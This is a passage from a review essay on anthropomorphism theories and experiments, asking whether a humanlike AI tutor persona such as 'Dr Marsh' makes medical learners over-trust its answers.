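| Whether descriptions made 30 gadgets sound unpredictable or controllable | 32 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1–7 |
| The same, with participants in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1–5 |
| Whether a robot mixed "yes" and "no" evenly or mostly gave one answer | 55 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1–5 |
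| Whether participants earned money for predicting a robot's actions or only watched | 63 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1–7 |

All the effects go in the predicted direction, but in three of the four experiments even the higher mean is near the bottom of the scale. Participants in those experiments still tended to think the device had no mind, though they were somewhat less sure of it.

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. In the controllable version, the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, the owner couldn't predict which it would do. People rated the unpredictable gadgets as more humanlike but also as less efficient (3.34 against 4.11) and less attractive. People can evidently see more of a mind in a device without thinking it works well, so anthropomorphism may not lead to trust.

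The researchers used the scanner to check whether people meant their answers literally. When people judged unpredictable gadgets, they showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other minds. That activity correlated with activity in other regions linked to such thinking. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the area also helps process rewards and prediction errors. Because an unpredictable gadget might cause prediction errors, the wider pattern of activity is better evidence that people meant their answers literally than activity in that area alone.

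In the third experiment, museum visitors in Chicago used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions of their own. Its answers were random, so no version was usefully reliable, and the versions differed only in their proportion of yes to no. Visitors rated the version whose answers were hardest to predict as the most humanlike, but the difference was statistically reliable only when compared with the version that mostly answered "no".

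The experiment with paid predictions is the most direct test of motivation, because everyone watched the same robot do the same things. It also helps to rule out the possibility that "unpredictable" just makes people think of humans. But the participants who predicted were both asked to predict and paid for correct answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of the payment. They also rated the robot slightly higher on traits such as usefulness and durability, and their humanlike ratings did not rise reliably more than their ratings of these other traits. General interest in the robot could explain some of the result.

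Waytz and colleagues tested in a sixth study whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the wish to understand it. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, with instructions to think of two of them as humanlike and describe the other two objectively. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the humanlike pair better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions were accurate. Waytz later asked whether people would be more likely to beat a chess computer if they anthropomorphized it, and left open whether the sense of mastery is real or an illusion of control. If it is an illusion, a student who thinks of the tutor as a person might wrongly feel able to tell when it is unsure of an answer.

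### Loneliness

Sociality motivation is the wish for contact and belonging. The theory predicts that people who lack human company will look for it in pets, gods and gadgets, so loneliness should raise anthropomorphism and a sense of connection to others should lower it.

Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo reported three supporting studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In the first, chronically lonely people saw technological gadgets as more humanlike. In the other two, participants who were made to feel lonely believed more strongly in supernatural agents such as God and described their pets in more humanlike terms. Further results suggested that a bad mood in general would not have had the same effect. Only the first study involved machines, and it was correlational.

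Later researchers disagree about whether lonelier people anthropomorphize more. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* describes a direct replication with a larger sample of 178 people, which found the correlation again. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced this tendency. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, studied 885 Americans online and found weak or no support for the link, whether with gadgets, pets or supernatural beings. A sample of that size would detect a correlation as small as 0.1 about 85% of the time. Reviewers also approved the study's plan before data collection, so the researchers could not choose the analysis that gave the most interesting answer.

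Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the result a non-replication and describes other studies since 2008 as mixed, particularly those that tried to induce loneliness. A reviewer's main concern was that the new participants gave low humanlike ratings, which could leave little variation for loneliness to explain. But the ratings varied enough to show that people rated gadgets as more humanlike when they considered them less controllable, as the theory predicts for effectance. At least for machines, the wish to predict has much better support as a motivation than the wish for company.

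### People who do it more

Some people see minds in things more readily than others do. In *Who Sees Human?* (2010), Epley's group presented a questionnaire to measure this as a stable trait. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues describe its format in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*. It has 15 items on anthropomorphism and 15 control items, each rated from 0 to 10. The anthropomorphism items concern qualities such as emotions, consciousness, intentions and free will in technology, animals and nature.

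People with higher scores showed more moral concern for nonhuman agents and placed more responsibility and trust in them. This is the closest that early work on the theory comes to trust in a tutor. But it is a difference between people, so it does not show that naming a device would make any one of them trust it more. The researchers also did not compare that trust with how often the agents deserved it.

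The scale predicts reactions to particular machines only modestly. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"* (2026), a study of robot pets, scores explained about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and about 4% in people's openness to having one as a companion. A medical school therefore could not use the scale to identify the students who will trust Dr Marsh too much.

### Attribution and habit

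CASA can explain a student thanking the tutor as a habit, while on Epley's theory the student has inferred, perhaps only half seriously, that the tutor has something like intentions. If Epley is right, it is reasonable to ask students whether the tutor seems to have a mind, and their answers should vary. But under CASA a sincere "no" would prove little, because students can thank the tutor out of habit without believing it has a mind.

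The theories also differ on whether learning about a machine makes people see it as less humanlike. In Epley's account, the better people understand a machine, the less they need to rely on their knowledge of humans to make sense of it. Phillips and de Visser expect this to happen with robots. People may attribute more human qualities to robots at first, when robots are new to them and they know little about them, and experience may limit those attributions later. Heyselaar's explanation for the failed politeness replication also involves novelty, though ratings of a computer's teaching are weak evidence of whether people thought it had a mind.

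Age differences weakly suggest that attribution and habit are separate. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults scored 53 on the questionnaire's anthropomorphism items and older adults 40, while the two groups rated the control items almost identically. But older adults were more sensitive on a priming task, which measured responses to animals' apparent emotions without asking about beliefs. The preprint on generations and CASA likewise found social responses to computers in older adults and none in those under 30. So younger people may be more willing to say that a machine has a mind but less inclined to treat it as if it did. These results come from different samples and tasks, one of them about animals, so the pattern needs a test in which the same people do both kinds of task.

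In practice, Epley's theory and CASA overlap more than their definitions suggest. Epley concedes that people curse a computer that crashes before a big presentation even though they know it can't be out to get them, so knowing better does not by itself correct the response. In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 73% of people said they cursed their computers. Waytz also reports that adults whose attention was divided were more likely to explain natural events as intentional. If correcting a humanlike impression also takes attention, Epley's theory, like CASA, predicts that tired students should respond more socially.

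### What the theory implies for a clinical learner

None of these experiments involved clinical students or language models, so the following applications are inferences from the theory.

Students who have learned how language models work should see less of a person in the software, if they think of it while using the tool. But knowing that a model produces text one fragment at a time does little to help them guess how a simulated patient will answer a question about alcohol. Thinking of the patient as a woman who is embarrassed about her drinking helps much more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Waytz quotes, described this strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act on them. Even well-informed students therefore have a reason to keep thinking of the software as a person. With an AI tutor, teaching students which kinds of question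 it tends to get wrong might work better than a lecture on how it generates text, since that would give them another way to predict it.

A simulated patient who gives unexpected answers should seem more humanlike than one who follows a script, though probably only up to a point. Waytz and colleagues note that people will explain a thing in nonhuman terms if it brings a more applicable concept to mind. A patient who avoids a question resembles a reluctant human, but one who mentions two children and later says she has none may make the student think of a software fault. The theory does not specify when unexpected answers stop suggesting a person and start suggesting a fault.

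Exam pressure should matter most when the software is the examiner. In the paid experiment, participants' reward depended on predicting the robot, and a student facing an AI examiner similarly has reason to wonder what "she" is looking for. A student revising with an AI tutor mainly needs to understand rheumatology, and pressure to do that may not increase the wish to understand the tutor. A bad mark might add to the effect. Waytz describes experiments in which people who lost money in a game were more likely to think they were playing against an intentional agent than a mindless computer. By the same reasoning, a student who fails might be readier than one who passes to see the examiner as harsh.

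Students on a distant placement, away from friends and family, should be more inclined to see the tutor as company. This is the weakest of the four inferences, because the link between loneliness and seeing gadgets as humanlike did not hold up in the largest sample, from Xiao and colleagues. They measured chronic loneliness, though, and a placement isolates people for only a few weeks or months. Studies that induced loneliness are a closer match, but their results are mixed too. A school therefore has little basis for assuming that students on remote placements see the tutor as more humanlike than students on campus do.

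## Do the two theories predict that a named persona will be over-trusted?

Nass and Epley both tried to explain why people treat things as human, not why people believe wrong answers, so predicting over-trust in Dr Marsh from their theories takes a chain of six steps.

| Step | CASA | Epley's theory | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona adds social cues | True by design | True by design | None |
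| The cues make learners respond socially | Yes, by habit | Yes, by leading them to infer a mind | The persona gets a stronger response than the neutral agent already gets |
| The response raises trust | Only if the habit is one of trusting | No prediction | Learners take the character to be well-meaning |
| The trust covers competence as well as warmth | Sometimes, through stereotypes about experts | No prediction | A likeable or mindful tutor seems more often right |
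| Learners act on their trust | Some evidence, though not for labels | No prediction | They have the time and the motive to use the tutor |
| They accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones | No prediction | No prediction | They cannot tell which answers are wrong |

CASA covers more of the chain than Epley's theory does, but neither covers the last step.

### Liking, believing and copying

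Under CASA, people treat a machine by the same rules as a person in its position, and they do not trust every person. A student may defer to Dr Marsh if they treat her as a consultant, but may not if they treat her as the software company's saleswoman. Epley's theory does not by itself predict trust either, because a student who sees intentions in the tutor could see bad ones. Epley's group did find a link between anthropomorphism and trust, but they only compared different people, so the link does not fill this gap.

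Even a student who trusts Dr Marsh may trust only her goodwill. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post and asked how much they trusted its ability, its integrity and its benevolence, meaning its attention to the user's interests. People who thought the assistant intelligent rated it higher on all three. Once the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more humanlike rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity.

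The researchers varied the assistant's functions and explanations, not its persona, and collected all the ratings at about the same time. Their analysis also assumes that seeming intelligent makes an assistant seem humanlike. If a humanlike manner instead makes software seem more intelligent, controlling for perceived intelligence removes part of that manner's effect. The result is a reason to measure perceived competence separately, but it does not prove that personas do not affect it.

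A title avoids this problem because "consultant rheumatologist", like the label on the specialist television, is itself a claim about competence, and a student could believe it without feeling any warmth towards Dr Marsh. The prediction of over-trust is therefore better founded for her title than for her face or friendly opening line.

The longer route, through warmth, would probably produce a small effect even if every step held. Suppose, using invented figures, that the persona raises social presence by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of presence raises trust in the tutor's competence by 0.4, and that each standard deviation of that trust raises acceptance of wrong answers by 0.4. If the persona works only through this route, it raises acceptance by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80%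 chance of detecting that effect.

The assumption that learners cannot pick out the wrong answers is the most plausible, because students mostly ask a tutor about things they do not know. Students who can check its suggestions may accept more of the good ones and still reject the wrong ones.

### A switch or a dimmer

The prediction also depends on students responding more strongly to the persona than to the neutral agent. If minimal cues are enough, as Reeves and Nass held, students already respond socially to the text box.

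How much a name and portrait add then depends on how the social response grows with the number of cues. If a few cues are enough to trigger the full response, both versions already trigger it and the persona adds nothing. If every extra cue strengthens the response, the persona adds something. The response could also level off, so that a name makes a large difference to a 1994 quiz program and a small one to a chatbot that already converses well. In that case, an experiment that compares a persona with a terse, form-like interface will overstate the effect of adding the same persona to a fluent tutor.

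Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, make the dimmer assumption explicit. They propose that, other things being equal, people respond more socially to a device with more cues or more human ones, and that the quality of the cues matters more than the number. They call a cue primary if it is enough by itself to make a device seem like a social being. Primary cues include a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. Secondary cues, such as language, movement, size and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough by themselves.

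By this account, Dr Marsh's portrait should evoke a stronger social response than anything else on the screen, unless she also speaks in a human voice. Her friendly opening line is language, which is a secondary cue, although Lombard and Xu note that warm, informal wording evokes a stronger response than cold, formal wording. Their example is a water bottle that reads "drink me" instead of "drink it".

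Neither list includes a name. Lombard and Xu treat identity as something people infer from cues, sometimes very few. They cite an experiment in which one robot had a German name and another a Turkish name, and participants judged the performance of the robot that shared their nationality more favourably. A name alone can therefore change how well a machine seems to perform, but the direction depends on who is judging, so "Dr Marsh" might raise some students' opinion of the tool and lower that of others.

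The distinction between primary and secondary cues only partly supports the prediction. Lombard and Xu also say that interactivity should be enough to prompt a social response, and every chatbot is interactive. They offer their claims as propositions for testing and acknowledge that nobody has established a ranking of cues.

The evidence is mixed on whether more social cues produce a stronger social response. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Li Gong in which digital characters seemed more competent and trustworthy the more humanlike they were, in a roughly linear relationship. This supports a graded version of CASA, and it is unusually relevant because it covers competence. But Lombard and Xu describe a 2010 experiment by E. J. Lee in which cartoon characters made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy without making its flattery more effective. If CASA were graded, a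 more humanlike flatterer should have been more effective. The characters evidently raised trust in some way other than making people apply social rules more strongly.

A strong social response doesn't have to involve trust, either. Lombard and Xu count the eerie feeling people get from an almost-human robot as a sign that they perceive it as a social being. A student who finds Dr Marsh's portrait creepy has responded socially, but may prefer the text box.

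### Why a plain machine might earn more trust

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar has proposed that people use a mental shortcut, the machine heuristic, which would reverse the prediction. They assume that machines perform better than humans, for instance because machines are precise and unbiased. In an early experiment, readers rated identical online news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. A humanlike interface should weaken the shortcut because it makes the machine seem less like a machine.

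This rival is most convincing for factual questions and marking. A student checking a drug dose wants something like a calculator, and the text box looks more like one than Dr Marsh does. Students know that human examiners differ in strictness, so an "automated score" might seem fairer than a mark from a named consultant. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) presents a scale for the belief and identifies six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Seeing machines as expert and fair is a reason to trust the plain machine for facts or marks, but seeing them as rigid is a reason to doubt it as a teacher of bedside manner.

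The advantage should therefore shrink or reverse when the task seems to call for feeling. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, report that people become more willing to use algorithms for subjective tasks when told that algorithms can detect and understand emotions. A human manner might similarly make students more willing to use a tutor that teaches them to break bad news.

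The evidence for the heuristic is less direct than the argument. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) reports an experiment in which 160 people making airline reservations were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, the type of agent made no difference to participants who did not already believe in the superiority of machines. But this compares a machine with a human, whereas a training tool is a machine with or without a persona. The experiment also measured willingness to share private information. Someone may give a machine a card number because they expect it to stay private, which has no bearing on whether the machine gives the right dose.

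Research on automated journalism, which has used the heuristic heavily, is inconclusive on this question. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) reports that some past comparisons of machine and human authors favoured the machine, some favoured the human, and some found no difference.

Still, the heuristic affects how to interpret an experiment on personas. If a persona lowers trust in drug doses and raises it in advice on breaking bad news, a study that averages the two tasks may find no effect. The effect should also depend on the character. "Sam, your study buddy" will probably lower trust, as the heuristic predicts, because the persona loses a machine's authority and gains little in return. A consultant persona is less likely to do so, because the title supplies another kind of authority. Where a persona does lower trust, the neutral agent is the version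 that students over-trust.

### When Dr Marsh gets one wrong

Expectation violation is a rival explanation that accepts the persona's early advantage but predicts a steeper fall in trust after an error. People expect human competence from a humanlike agent, so an error disappoints them more than the same error from a plain tool would. Lombard and Xu suggest that, for people with unrealistically high expectations, every disappointment draws attention to the fact that the agent is a machine and weakens their social response. They list expectancy violation theory, which Judee Burgoon developed to explain how people react to each other's unexpected behaviour, among the theories researchers could adapt to machines.

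Some findings point the other way. Lombard and Xu cite a 2013 study in which people preferred a robot that occasionally made the wrong gesture to one that always gestured perfectly. In research in the Epley tradition, unpredictable gadgets also seemed more humanlike, though less efficient. But a wrong gesture is a much smaller fault than a wrong diagnosis, and liking a robot is different from believing it. Mao and colleagues also cite evidence that humanlike design can make trust fall less when a system becomes less reliable.

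Whether learners accept more errors from a persona than from a neutral agent can depend on how soon they catch a mistake. In the earlier invented example, learners accept 60% of wrong answers from the persona and 40% from the neutral agent. Suppose these rates drop to 30% and 35% after learners catch the tutor in a mistake. If the tutor gives 20 wrong answers and learners first catch a mistake after *k* of them, they accept 0.60*k* + 0.30(20 − *k*) errors from the persona and 0.40*k* + 0.35(20 − *k*) from the neutral agent. The two totals are equal at *k* = 4, so learners accept fewer errors from the persona if they catch a mistake sooner than that and more if they catch one later.

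Students are poorly equipped to notice a mistake early. Those who changed to the juvenile diagnosis in the rheumatology trial had no reason to feel let down by the model unless someone told them it was wrong. Expectation violation should therefore protect learners best against obvious errors, such as a drug that does not exist, and least against plausible errors that only an expert would recognise.

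### The "double-edged sword"

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that his chatbot ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) take up his warning in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* and state the worry for education most strongly. They argue that people evolved to detect agents quickly and that conversation is a powerful sign of an agent, so students will see minds in chatbots and therefore trust their errors. The article reports no new data, so the strength of the argument depends on the existing evidence for each step.

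Reinecke and colleagues begin with the idea that it was safer for our ancestors to mistake the wind for a lion than to miss a real one. In an experiment they cite, participants looked for other beings while walking through a virtual forest that contained none. People "detected" more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but their expectations mattered most. Those led to believe there was a 95% chance of meeting someone detected more beings than those led to believe the chance was 5%. Reinecke and colleagues compare the mist to present uncertainty about AI. The effect of expectations also suggests that the tendency is easier to influence than their phrase "seemingly irresistible" implies, because a school can change what its students expect.

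The evidence on conversation comes largely from infants. In one study, babies of 12 to 13 months watched an adult chat with a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box then swivelled, the babies looked where it was pointing, as they would follow a person's gaze. The box had no face and no words, so turn-taking was apparently enough for the babies to treat it as an agent. This supports the claim that chatbots seem like agents, but it weakens the case against personas in particular, because the text box takes turns just as Dr Marsh does. Most of the argument predicts too much trust in chatbots generally, with no difference between the two versions.

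Reinecke and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw Amazon's Alexa as more humanlike also trusted it more. However, one of the trust statements was about knowing how to use Alexa to get tasks done, which a person could agree with while doubting its answers. In another study, people's anthropomorphic beliefs after a session with a simulated language model predicted how trustworthy they found it. Both results are correlations, and someone who enjoys a product may rate it highly on everything. The closest match to a persona is research in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had features such as a name, a gender and a voice. Presentation did affect trust there, but those people were judging how a car drove, not how well it answered questions.

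Reinecke and colleagues then "expect" people who find chatbots more humanlike to trust both accurate and inaccurate content more often. Their argument that higher trust leads to over-reliance depends on this step, but they have no direct evidence for it. They also acknowledge cases in which students would have done better by trusting the software more. Their main evidence of unreliability is that GPT-4 invented between 11% and 43% of its references, depending on the question. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better tutor would warrant more trust.

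Humanlike design can also motivate learners. In studies of school materials, drawings with some humanlike detail, such as blood platelets with arms and legs, improved pupils' memory and their ability to apply what they had learned. The most humanlike drawings did no better than the least humanlike ones. When Reinecke and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that chatbots work the same way, but if they do, a school might need only a modestly humanlike persona to get the benefit.

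### Where the predictions part

The theories disagree most usefully about the effect of telling students that the tutor is software. CASA predicts that it will change little, because the Stanford participants responded socially to computers even though they knew what they were using. Lombard and Xu add that people respond without much thought when cues are plentiful and highly human, and more deliberately when cues are sparse. A label should then have the least effect when the tutor has a face and a voice, which is when a school would most want it to work.

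On Epley's theory, disclosure should matter only to learners with the knowledge and motive to correct a humanlike impression, and the sentence "You are talking to an AI" provides little of either. Reinecke and colleagues propose a lesson that comes closer to providing both. A teacher would explain how language models go wrong and why people see minds in them, then show the class a mostly sound AI analysis of *Hamlet* that includes a scene Shakespeare never wrote. They call this inoculation, by analogy with exposing people to weakened misinformation, and it is untested for this purpose. In one study that Mao and colleagues cite, training changed the humanlike language people used about AI but not how humanlike they said it was or how much they trusted it, which gives some reason to doubt the approach.

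The machine heuristic's prediction is the most worrying, since the word "AI" could make students more confident in the tutor's facts. The table compares a persona with a neutral agent that gives the same answers, and its last column shows the expected effect of telling learners that the persona is software.

| Theory | Warmth | Perceived competence | Acceptance of wrong answers | Effect of disclosure |
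|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASA, if minimal cues suffice | Little difference | Higher only if a title or stereotype implies expertise | Higher only if learners defer to the title and cannot check | Little |
| CASA with graded cues (Lombard and Xu) | Higher, mainly because of a face or human voice | No prediction without an added link from social response to competence | Higher only with that link and no means of checking | Little, and least for the most humanlike personas |
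| Epley's theory | Higher if learners infer good intentions | No prediction | No prediction without added links to trust and reliance | Weakens the humanlike impression when learners have the knowledge and motive to correct it |
| Machine heuristic | No clear prediction | Lower for facts and marking, possibly higher for subjective tasks | Lower for facts | May raise trust in facts |
| Expectation violation | Higher at first | Higher at first, then lower after an error that learners notice | Higher until learners notice an error, then lower | Lowers expectations, so trust falls less after an error |

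## Does a human name or manner raise trust and reliance in experiments?

The experiment people most often cite for a persona effect took place in a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) gave some people an ordinary car, others a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the named car most to perform competently, as measured by questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signs.

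The unnamed self-driving car served as a neutral agent, which many later experiments lack. But the name, gender and voice were added together, and any one of them could have produced the whole effect. The result is little help to a designer deciding whether to call a text tutor "Dr Marsh", because the effect may have come entirely from the voice.

Cohn and colleagues (2024) tested speech and first-person wording as separate cues in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. More than 2,000 Americans used a simulated language model that answered in text or in text with speech, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". When the model also spoke, people found it more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised rated accuracy and lowered rated risk in only one context. Voice therefore seems to be a stronger cue than first-person wording, as Lombard and Xu's list of primary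 cues would suggest. The study did not test the effect of a name.

More recent experiments mostly use text chatbots, and their results differ for warmth, competence and behaviour.

### Warmth and benevolence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, used written instructions to set a chatbot's manner and gave it no name. Their 115 participants were mostly young adults in Los Angeles. Each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot and rated it after every two. For 58 of them, the chatbot showed every combination of minimal, medium and maximal warmth and competence. For the others, it varied in empathy.

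Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points out of 7 and feelings of closeness by 0.8, while competence had no detectable effect on human-likeness. About 1.0 of the 1.3 points came between minimal and medium warmth, and the further increase from medium to maximal was not statistically reliable. This fits a social response that levels off as cues accumulate, and it suggests that a friendly persona would add most to a tutor that is otherwise cold. Current chatbots mostly aren't cold. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that people rated even a deliberately neutral assistant at 4.5 out of 7 for warmth.

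The cleanest test of a name comes from a study of financial advice. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, nearly all American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was named "David" or "bot#156", had a picture of a person or a computer, and wrote in a friendly, conversational style or a detached, procedural one. The researchers varied these three cues independently, making eight versions. The version with all three machine-like settings is close to a neutral agent.

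The name made almost no difference to how human the chatbot seemed, with "David" scoring 3.86 out of 7 and "bot#156" scoring 3.85. The 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.11 standard deviations either side of zero, so any effect of the name was slight. The photograph added 0.20 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the friendly style added 0.29 points, a small effect of 0.18 standard deviations.

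Adding David's name and photograph to a mechanical style did not improve its score. That version scored 0.65 points below the fully human one and slightly below the one with no human cues, though the second difference was well within chance. Adding a name and portrait to form-like replies may therefore not make a tool seem any more like a character. However, "David" is only a first name and carries none of the authority of a title like "consultant rheumatologist".

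When people do see an assistant as humanlike, they tend to think it means well. In the Reddit experiment, at the same level of perceived intelligence, each additional standard deviation of perceived human-likeness was associated with a 0.34 higher rating of benevolence but only a 0.02 higher rating of ability. Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which social cues in an interface raised ratings of benevolence without changing ratings of ability or integrity.

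Some of the biggest shifts come from health studies. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026) showed online participants screenshots of a triage consultation, in which a doctor or an AI advises a patient on what care to seek. The humanlike AI had a human doctor's photograph, a name and first-person wording, and was labelled as AI. The plainer AI had a humanlike face but no name or first-person wording. Among 210 people, closeness ratings averaged 3.99 out of 7 for the plainer AI, 5.59 for the humanlike AI and 5.69 for a human doctor.

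In a second experiment, with 355 people, this depended on the complaint. When the patient had a sore throat and a cough, the humanlike AI scored about the same as the human doctor (5.38 against 5.34). When the symptoms suggested HIV, it scored well below the human doctor (3.98 against 5.64) but above the plain AI (2.91).

Chen and colleagues conclude that people trust a humanlike AI more, but the comparisons they report between the two AI versions measure closeness. Their trust comparisons are between a human doctor and AI. The closeness questions include whether the doctor understands the patient's feelings, so the result is best classified as a finding about warmth.

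The gap may also be inflated. After the screenshots, Chen and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen a "low-anthropomorphism AI", a "high-anthropomorphism AI" or a human, and removed everyone who chose wrongly. This left only participants who had noticed the intended difference.

### Competence

A persona has less effect on ratings of competence. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points out of 7, while doing the same for warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth also increased perceived competence by 0.4. But the competence instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it said it, so users who distrusted the least competent version were probably right to.

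People also saw the chatbot as more humanlike when they discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history (4.1 vs. 3.3), but their trust did not differ detectably by topic. Students may therefore find a tutor that teaches how to break bad news more humanlike than one that teaches pharmacology, but not trust it more.

Reani and colleagues measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill. The chatbot's name, photograph and style did not reliably change either kind, alone or in combination. Yet people who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues infer that the cues work indirectly, by shaping how human the chatbot seems.

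The friendly style raised human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlations between human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, this would raise cognitive trust by about 0.18 × 0.39 = 0.07 standard deviations and affective trust by about 0.18 × 0.59 = 0.11. The true effects are probably smaller, since the correlations are unlikely to be entirely causal. Even with 1,256 people, the experiment needed an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore compatible with the style affecting trust through human-likeness, but any such effect is small.

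Human-likeness was less strongly linked to both kinds of trust among people who knew more about the subject, and its link to perceived risk also differed. Reani and colleagues asked people how much they knew about finance and how risky it would be to follow the chatbot's recommendation. Among those who rated their knowledge as low, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust, and the direct link was close to zero. Among those who rated it as high, the reduction through cognitive trust was 0.06 points, and human-likeness was also directly associated with 0.16 points *more* perceived risk.

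Together, these two paths make a humanlike advisor's advice look slightly safer to novices and slightly riskier to people who think they know the subject. I would not use this pattern to predict how students and consultants differ, because the differences are a tenth of a point or less on a seven-point scale, and the full model explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk. The researchers did not randomise how human each person found the chatbot. The task also had no correct investment, so we can't tell which group judged the risk better.

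Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a medical title, reported in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*. In late 2022, they showed 494 Black American women aged 40 to 74 an animated preview of a chatbot that encourages breast cancer screening. Four versions featured "Ebony", a Black woman who was either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor and who wrote either directly or politely. The control gave the same information with no name, portrait or first-person wording.

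On a five-point trust scale, the doctor scored 3.71 and the control 3.53, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.04). The survivor scored 3.68, which was not reliably above the control. The test across all five versions found no reliable difference (*p* = 0.29), so the doctor's advantage is fragile. The doctor scored only 0.03 points above the survivor (95% interval about −0.11 to 0.17, calculated from the reported figures), so the doctor's title may have added nothing to the effect of the rest of the persona. But a survivor can also claim expertise, and the trust scale measured benevolence and perceived risk as well as competence.

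Participants' comments show how a persona can reduce trust. Eleven women in the doctor groups objected to the name as stereotyped, patronising or otherwise inappropriate, compared with five in the survivor groups. Others disliked a chatbot's claim that a mammogram had saved its life, and one participant said this made the chatbot feel a little untrustworthy. An AI tutor that claimed to have worked on the wards would invite the same complaint.

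Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, found a far stronger effect when they varied a chatbot's picture. They showed 80 students in Shenzhen 18 still images of a medical chatbot, which had an abstract icon, a cartoon face or a photograph of a real face, and either used sympathetic phrases or did not. The trust scale included an item on whether the chatbot's recommendations are generally reliable. Trust rose from icon to cartoon to photograph, and sympathetic phrases raised it further, especially with the photograph. Appearance explained 90% of the variance in trust that was left after accounting for the other factors, which is a very large effect for a change of picture.

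Ouyang and colleagues also tracked the students' eyes and found that they spent about 13% less time looking at the conversation with the photograph than with the icon, adjusted for the size of each area. Looking less could plausibly make errors easier to miss, even if students don't trust the face. The study doesn't show this effect, because the messages contained no planted mistakes.

### What people do with the advice

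Few of these experiments recorded a decision, but one by Yazan and colleagues did. In it, 407 British adults approved or rejected a budget for an invented city called Harborview. The budget followed experts' advice to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, at the expense of other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

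The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. In the warm versions it added greetings, emojis and praise for the participant's questions. In some versions it also explained its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. It had no name in any version.

The neutral assistant without personal references reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral version. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

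Decisions barely differed between versions of the assistant. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Even the neutral version persuaded most of the people who had first approved the budget, as one would expect if a fluent chatbot needs no persona to be influential. But every participant had an assistant, so the experiment can't rule out that a printed page with the same arguments would have done as well.

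The experiment could have missed a modest effect on decisions. Roughly 290 people had approved the budget at first, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between the warm and neutral versions. The persona of the invented tutor described earlier raised acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The experiment would probably have detected an effect that large, but not a rise of 5 points. Harborview's budget also had no correct answer, so switching sides was reliance but cannot count as over-reliance.

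Another mismatch between trust and behaviour was that participants who called themselves more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often. A medical school that surveyed such students about trust would wrongly conclude that they were more cautious about following the assistant.

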